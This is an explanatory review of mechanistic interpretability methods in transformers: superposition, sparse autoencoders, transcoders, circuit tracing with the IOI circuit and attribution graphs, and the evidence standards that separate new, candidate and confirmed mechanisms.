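# How interpretability research tells new mechanisms in transformer models from confirmed ones

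## Features, circuits and the difference between new and confirmed

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Developers choose how a network learns, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Nobody writes down the method those weights carry out, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They try to find a mechanism, which is an account of which internal parts pass which information to which others to produce an answer.

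*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern field from people inspecting single neurons by hand to tools that extract candidate features from models with billions of parameters. It describes the field's standards as still evolving, with researchers in recent papers asking for claims that others can falsify and reproduce. Whether the evidence supports a mechanism found with such tools is a separate question from whether somebody had described it before, and a finding can do well on one and badly on the other.

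### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. That vector is the first value of the *residual stream*, a running total the model keeps at each token position. Components in each layer read from the stream and add their outputs back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. An *activation* is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position.

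Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions (it "attends" to those with high weight) and adds a transformed copy of what it reads there to the current position's residual stream. One pair of matrices determines where the head attends, and a second pair determines what it copies. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at layer $i$ and $h_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th head there, the attention step changes $x_i$ into $x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of the field's early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

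Each attention head only adds a term to a sum, so an experimenter can remove or swap that term, let the later layers run as usual, and see how the output changes.

### Why single neurons are a poor guide

Reading such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Researchers call a neuron like this *polysemantic*.

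The leading explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which treats a *feature* as a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or variable. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, because when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. The interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite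 pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the arithmetic for the simplest case, two features and a single dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the dimension stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The reading is wrong only when both are on. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, or for one input in ten thousand when $p$ is one in a hundred.

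Toy networks do learn superposition, but it is less clear how far it accounts for polysemantic neurons in real language models. If a network stores its features at right angles to each other but rotates them away from the neuron axes, every neuron will respond to several features without any superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful. They add that "feature" still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Elhage and colleagues had earlier considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

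### Sparse autoencoders

If features do not line up with neurons, researchers need some other way to find their directions. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that they train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

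$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ numbers. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and multiplies by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, whose $n$ rows each measure how far $x$ points in one direction; $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the threshold for each row, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. That leaves $z$, a list of $n$ values, one for each *latent*, as researchers call a unit of an SAE. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, the direction which that latent contributes to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Training then minimises

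$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. An unwanted side effect is that the penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to stay on. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK variant,

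$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, so that the loss needs only its first term. A close relative, the *transcoder*, learns to reproduce what an MLP layer outputs from what the layer takes in.

Neither loss measures whether a latent is meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no structure worth studying. Real SAEs also miss some of the information in the activations. When the same team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Researchers therefore have to check whether a latent matches a feature that the model uses.

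### Circuits, and the experiments that test them

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components or latents, with the connections between them, that researchers propose carries out some behaviour. When the parts are latents active on one prompt, researchers usually draw the circuit as an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how much each latent contributes to the next. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, stress that the definition is operational, in that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and score the result.

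The field's standard example is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A comparison prompt has the same structure but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, this prompt has no single correct answer. A convenient measure of the model's preference is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

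*Activation patching* uses both sentences. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, saves the activations, and then runs the Mary prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its counterpart from the Alice run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the answer depended on what that component carried. The experimenter can also copy an activation from the Mary run into the Alice run to test whether that component is enough to restore the answer. Patching cannot reveal computation that is the same for both prompts. Both call for a person's name, so this pair cannot show how the model predicts that a name should come next.

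*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with a value from another prompt. The choice matters because the component may never produce zero, and later layers may depend on its usual output as a kind of constant. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, since every IOI sentence repeats one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore averaged over three-name sentences like the Alice example, separately for each template. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name filled which role.

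*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. The circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.

### The IOI circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, picked IOI because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They then worked backwards from the output, mainly using *path patching*, a finer form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen paths.

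Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and mark the name as repeated. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that mark to make the name mover heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model a second way to detect the repetition. Backup name movers do the copying when the ordinary name movers are ablated, while negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of the circuit, although the model could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first.

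They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- *Faithfulness.* The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ came to 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- *Completeness.* A model might use two parallel routes, either of which is enough, and a circuit with only one of them would still look faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore required that circuit and model stay close after losing the same heads: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. It was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. A search that hunted for bad cases, however, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect.
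- *Minimality.* Every head should matter under some condition. For each one they found a set of other heads to remove such that removing this head as well moved the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The result is mixed, and Wang and colleagues reported it that way. Bayat Makou and colleagues later cited findings that the circuit fails on some harmless inputs of the same task, and that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The IOI circuit is still the usual reference point, largely because so much is known about it. It is familiar enough that GPT-5, in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), explains the circuit and names individual heads as earlier publications had reported them.

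### Two directions of work

Researchers use SAEs and circuit methods in two ways. In the first, they start from latents that nobody chose in advance, study how these combine on a prompt, and propose an explanation for a computation that had none. In the second, they start from a behaviour they already understand and check whether the method finds the mechanism they expect. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish finding roles for a network's components from finding components for roles specified in advance.

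Gao and colleagues did the second kind of work when they collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and measured how well the best single SAE latent performed each one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an SAE study of GPT-2 small, uses IOI partly because its results can be compared with the published circuit.

Gao and colleagues concede that their test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and distinguish between using SAEs to work with known concepts and using them to discover unknown ones. They argue that SAEs have done worse than simple baselines on tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as detecting it in a text or steering a model towards it, but have done well where the concept is the thing to be found. If they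 are right, poor results on known concepts need not discredit SAEs as tools of discovery, but good results on known concepts also provide little support for a new discovery, which needs evidence of its own.

### New and confirmed

The field has no agreed definition of "new" or "confirmed", so the definitions here are working ones. A *candidate mechanism* is a proposed account of a computation that has not yet passed tests independent of the search that produced it. A *confirmed mechanism* has passed such tests within a stated range of models and inputs. A mechanism is *new* if no earlier work described it. Some researchers set a lower bar for novelty. Peng and colleagues, for example, call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand, even if it turns out to be ordinary.

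The hardest part of confirming a mechanism is getting evidence independent of the search that found it. If a search selects heads because they move the logit difference, the fact that they move it is not further evidence for the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues complain that work in the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

Confirmation also comes in degrees. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The weakest is that a model's activations hold some information about the feature. The next three are that a given type of decoder can read it accurately, that researchers have recovered its actual direction, and that the model behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the proposed route, and the sixth is that the account predicts the results of interventions it was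 not fitted to. They warn that evidence for one level does not automatically establish the others.

The 2022 IOI study contains all four combinations of known or new with confirmed or unconfirmed, judged as things stood at the time.

Induction heads were already known when Wang and colleagues found them through path patching on sentences about names. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) had described what they do. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, then at the next A an induction head attends to that B and raises its logit. Wang and colleagues tested the heads they had found on repeated sequences of random tokens, and two heads showed both the attention and the copying. This confirmed them in one respect, since the test sequences were unrelated to the sentences used in the search.

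The 2021 paper had already described how a head's weights can produce this behaviour, but that account was not confirmed for those two heads. Wang and colleagues say that they skipped the corresponding check of the parameters for lack of time. They also did not work out how the two heads function in this circuit, where other heads use their output to locate the first "John".

The backup name movers were new, and reasonably well confirmed. Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Using a second round of path patching, they found other heads doing the copying and added the eight strongest to the circuit. The completeness test with random subsets gave some independent support, since the full circuit stayed close to the model while a reduced circuit without the backups fell well short of it. The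 reduced circuit also lacked the negative name movers, so the difference can't be attributed to the backups alone. The suggested cause was dropout, which switched off parts of GPT-2 at random during training and so would have rewarded spare capacity, but this remained a guess.

The effect of the negative name movers was clear enough, but the explanation of their purpose was new and unconfirmed. Patching them raised the logit difference. With the sign of their output reversed, they put the attended name among the top five tokens in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated, without testing the idea, that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the training loss when a confident guess is wrong.

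## Tracing a circuit from learned features

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit out of attention heads, and a single head can do several unrelated jobs. They also chose a task whose solution they could write down in advance. Feature-based methods are meant to avoid both limits. They use latents as the parts of the circuit and search all of them for the ones that matter on a given input, so they can find a mechanism that nobody had in mind. The result is a candidate mechanism, and how far to trust it depends on which steps were search, which were a person's reading of the search results, and which were tests that could have failed.

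### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They placed them at the output of every attention layer and MLP layer and on the residual stream. Swapping in the imperfect reconstructions would change what the model does, so Marks and colleagues kept the remainder:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

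Here $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ on this input, $v_i$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Because the two sides are equal, replacing the activation with this sum leaves the model's output the same, but an experimenter can then change one latent without changing the others. The term $\varepsilon(x)$ becomes an *error node*, which can affect the output but can't be interpreted. In these SAEs it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

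The search uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure $m$ of the output, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Activation patching gives the effect of a single latent $a$ as the change in $m$ when the latent takes its value from the second input:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

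Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its activation had numbers, and patching them one at a time would take far too long. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If $m$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of the latent, and the latent differs by 2 between the two inputs, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly, and it was too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The experiments therefore used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two values.

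The nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold go into the circuit, and a similar calculation selects the edges. Every step up to this point is part of the search. People then read the texts that activate each remaining latent and give the latent a name.

To test the result, Marks and colleagues used a version of faithfulness that is a ratio rather than a gap:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

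$m(M)$ is the average score of the full model, $m(C)$ is the score when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when every node is set to its average value. A value of 1 means the circuit recovers the full score, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every node ablated. On sentences not used in the search, a feature circuit of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half.

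That comparison unfairly favors the latents, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is one number. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits' maximum faithfulness dropped severely. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since components in the earliest layers tend to handle specific words that may not recur in new sentences.

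The circuit they interpreted in most detail was much less faithful. It covers agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to match "athlete", not "managers". They set a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes, including some error nodes, and a faithfulness of 0.21. In their account, one route uses latents that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, latents that detect the clause boundary help carry this information to the end of the clause.

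The mechanism that people can read accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on this task. That figure applies only to this circuit at this threshold. A lower threshold would include more nodes but leave more for a person to label, so a circuit small enough to explain may omit most of the computation.

Marks and colleagues tested the labels separately in one application. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then went through the classifier's circuit and ablated the latents that looked irrelevant to profession, without seeing any data in which gender and profession didn't match. On balanced data, profession accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the rate at which the classifier's output matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The labels were therefore good enough to pick out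 latents for removal. The experiment gives less evidence about whether the circuit's edges were right.

### Transcoder circuits

The weakest part of an SAE circuit is its edges, the connections between latents. An SAE latent before an MLP layer affects one after it through many nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection varies with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this latent activates a later one on a particular prompt, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent can be active on another prompt without having this effect.

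One way to trace a circuit through an MLP layer is to replace the layer with a transcoder. A transcoder has almost the same formulas and sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it learns to compute the layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations that the model has already computed.

Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct connection between two latents follows from the structure of the residual stream. Suppose that latent $i$ in an early layer has the value $z_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$. It adds the vector $z_i d_i$ to the stream, and that vector is still part of the sum when a later transcoder reads from it. Latent $j$ in the later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder direction $e_j$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

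$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. Researchers can compute the second from the weights alone. If the second factor is 0.5, latent $i$ adds 2 to the input of $j$ on any prompt where $i$ has the value 4.

A large fixed weight between two latents does not guarantee that the model ever uses the connection. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) later found that many strong weights link latents that were never active together in its data. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so some of their directions overlap by accident. Researchers can filter these weights by how often two latents are active together, but the filter may remove real connections in which one latent keeps another inactive.

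Attention complicates the tracing. When a head moves information from one token to another, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply that information's contribution by the weight the head gives to the earlier token. They use the weight the model computes on the given prompt and do not explain it.

To find a circuit, researchers start from a latent of interest, compute how much every earlier latent and attention head contributes to it, keep the largest contributors, and repeat the calculation for each one. This search is greedy, meaning it drops weak contributors at every step without checking whether they matter in combination.

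Researchers can also use the weights to help name a latent. Multiplying the latent's encoder direction by the vector for each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate it most directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames, most of them Polish.

Transcoder latents were about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents of each kind from the same layer of a larger Pythia model and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for a transcoder variant with an added linear shortcut from input to output. Its latents were easier to interpret than those of an SAE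 that degraded the model's predictions by the same amount.

### Attribution graphs

With one transcoder per layer, the same concept often turns up as a string of near-identical latents in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. They therefore trained *cross-layer transcoders* (CLTs), in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

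$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the contributions from latents in that layer and every earlier one.

Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT (10 million latents) had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

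A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is too unreliable for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They measure the CLT's error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that set where each head attends) and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. The local replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly. It would do so however poor the CLT was, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. The local model is useful because the direct effects between latents are linear on that one prompt, and researchers can add them up.

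The attribution graph comes from this local model. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the value of the source latent and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear path between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges entering a latent sum to its value before the threshold.

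Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as an arbitrary compromise between preserving important paths and keeping the graph readable.

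After pruning, researchers interpret the remaining latents. They read texts that activate each latent, label it, and merge latents with similar roles into a *supernode*. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

Researchers can mislabel latents even in a simple domain. In one study of two-digit addition, they ran all 10,000 problems to see exactly when each latent was active, which exposed errors in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for sums that end in 5. They expected such mistakes to be worse for topics such as refusal, where nobody can list every case.

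Finally, researchers test the graph in the original model by suppressing or strengthening a supernode and checking whether other latents and the output change as predicted.

### The rhyme-planning trace

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million latents. In one case they asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

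A model might write this line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it might already represent "rabbit" when the line begins, with that representation affecting the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find the first process, and they call the second planning.

They searched for the circuit by computing an attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit". Some of the most important latents were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

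The researchers interpreted the latents and fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not redraw the groups to fit the results. In their account, latents on the word "it" activate latents for rhymes with that sound. These activate latents at the line break for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" latents then feed into latents at the end of the line that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

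*Tests.* The basic intervention suppressed the planned words or the rhyme latents at the line break, or injected others, and the probabilities of the final word changed as the graph predicted. The other interventions asked for more than the graph of "rabbit" had supplied:

- Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a latent for "green" taken from another poem, trying each token position in turn. This changed the final word only at the line break.
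- A second graph, traced back from the word "like", showed the same "rabbit" latents promoting latents for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed to fit "habit".
- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected a latent for "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the line again. It ended on the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about grey clouds and falling rain, for example, the "green" latent led to "And all the world is wet and green".

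Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, suppressing a latent is almost certain to have the predicted effect on latents directly connected to it, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Such an intervention is a real test only of effects further along the path. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The rhyme case is well supported by that standard, since the position test, the changed wording and the new poems all concern text the model produced.

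The 70% figure shows that injecting these latents can steer a line, but not how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned in the rest or the CLT had missed the relevant latents. Earlier work they cite had already found evidence of planning in language models. They added a particular route, from rhyme to candidate word to sentence structure, in one production model. How widely this route holds is a question for the later studies of planning.

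### What the graphs leave out

The published cases are a selection of the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Reconstruction error accounts for part of the information lost. The 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active on an average token. In a graph, this error appears as nodes that influence others but have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect with a *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through latents. One example graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with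 separate transcoders for each layer. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. The graph showed latents for refusal at the start of the reply but not what had activated them.

Pruning and simplification remove more. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens rather than errors. The diagrams in the two Anthropic papers are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as latents that recognise an arithmetic problem. The diagrams therefore have no equivalent of the 0.21 that Marks and colleagues reported, and there is no reason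 to assume that their figure would be higher.

Attribution graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends to a particular token, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph shows "Sally" in the earlier text leading to "Sally" in the output, but not why the head attended there, which is the whole mechanism. Older methods, which studied attention heads directly, could explain this case. For a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise shows that the answer came from the token after "(B)" but not how the model picked out (B) as correct.

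The graphs also omit inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. Lindsey and colleagues traced some invented answers to "can't answer" latents that other latents had switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents, which a graph of a single prompt would not have shown, by comparing prompts about a known person with prompts about an unknown one.

Ameisen and colleagues ran two broader checks of how well the graphs predict the original model. First, over 20 prompts, they ablated each latent and compared the effect on later latents with the influence in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Second, they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

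The case studies look better than this partly because they test less. Researchers typically change a whole supernode at once, check the direction of the effect but not its size, and try several layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. Setting a latent to zero often changes too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Such an intervention can confirm a rough outline but leaves most of the graph's detailed predictions untested.

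### What researchers use now

Sparse feature circuits and the first transcoder circuits are now mainly of historical interest, but attribution graphs still use their central ideas, error nodes and weight-based connections. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds these graphs for popular open-weights models. It works with both per-layer transcoders and CLTs, and lets users set latents to chosen values and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents, hosts the graph viewer and a report on replications and extensions, written jointly by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

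The attention gap has narrowed since the original papers. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use interactions between latents at the two token positions to explain where a head attends, and add this information to the graph. The calculation works on pairs of latents, one at each position, so the number of possible explanations grows much faster than for ordinary edges.

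Reconstruction error remains large. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base. The JumpReLU recipe of Ameisen and colleagues, with a newer sparsity penalty, left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and 41% of the latents had stopped activating. Zhuo and colleagues then fixed the total number of active latents at 360 per token, with their distribution across layers learned during training. This lowered the unexplained variance to 27% and raised the completeness and replacement scores of the resulting graphs. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. With ten latents active per token in every layer, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 was unexplained.

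### Whether training rewards the wrong circuit

Even with a lower reconstruction error, a CLT might not follow the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues present short paths as one of the CLT's main advantages. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. They also recognised that the shorter paths could misrepresent the model. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this exchange. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

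*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that such shortcuts follow from how CLTs are trained. Its main evidence is a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew its mechanism. The network takes four binary inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Its first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A CLT trained on this network reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no latents in the second. Instead, its first-layer latents formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A circuit read from the CLT would therefore have one step, but the real network uses two, and breaking the link between its layers destroys the answer.

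The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty. For each latent $i$ in layer $\ell$, the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues pays a cost proportional to

$$\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins the latent's decoder vectors for all later layers into one long vector. If a latent writes to four layers with vectors of equal length, the joined vector is only twice as long as one of them, because lengths combine as the square root of a sum of squares. The latent therefore costs at most twice as much as a latent that writes to one layer, whereas four separate latents would cost four times as much. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent can add further layers almost for free. When training limits only the number of active latents, as TopK does, the extra layers cost nothing at all. Training thus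 favours an early latent that writes the result of a later step over a second latent that represents the step.

How much this matters in language models is less certain. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table can be small. Real text would often need a far larger table, which could make learning the intermediate steps more efficient. The researchers behind the argument also compared the two kinds of transcoder in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it completed a standard software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT had no such latents, and its results suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the disagreement cannot show which tool was wrong.

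Some of the earlier measurements by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs do not have a large disadvantage. When they perturbed replacement models built from per-layer transcoders, the direction of the response matched the original model about as well as it did with CLTs, and the size of the errors grew slightly faster over several layers than with CLTs. Per-layer transcoders are therefore not a safe reference for what the model does. A shortcut that predicts the model's output on every input, including unusual ones, is harmless if prediction is the only goal, but it does not show whether the model worked through an intermediate step or recalled a stored answer, and researchers often trace circuits to find that out.

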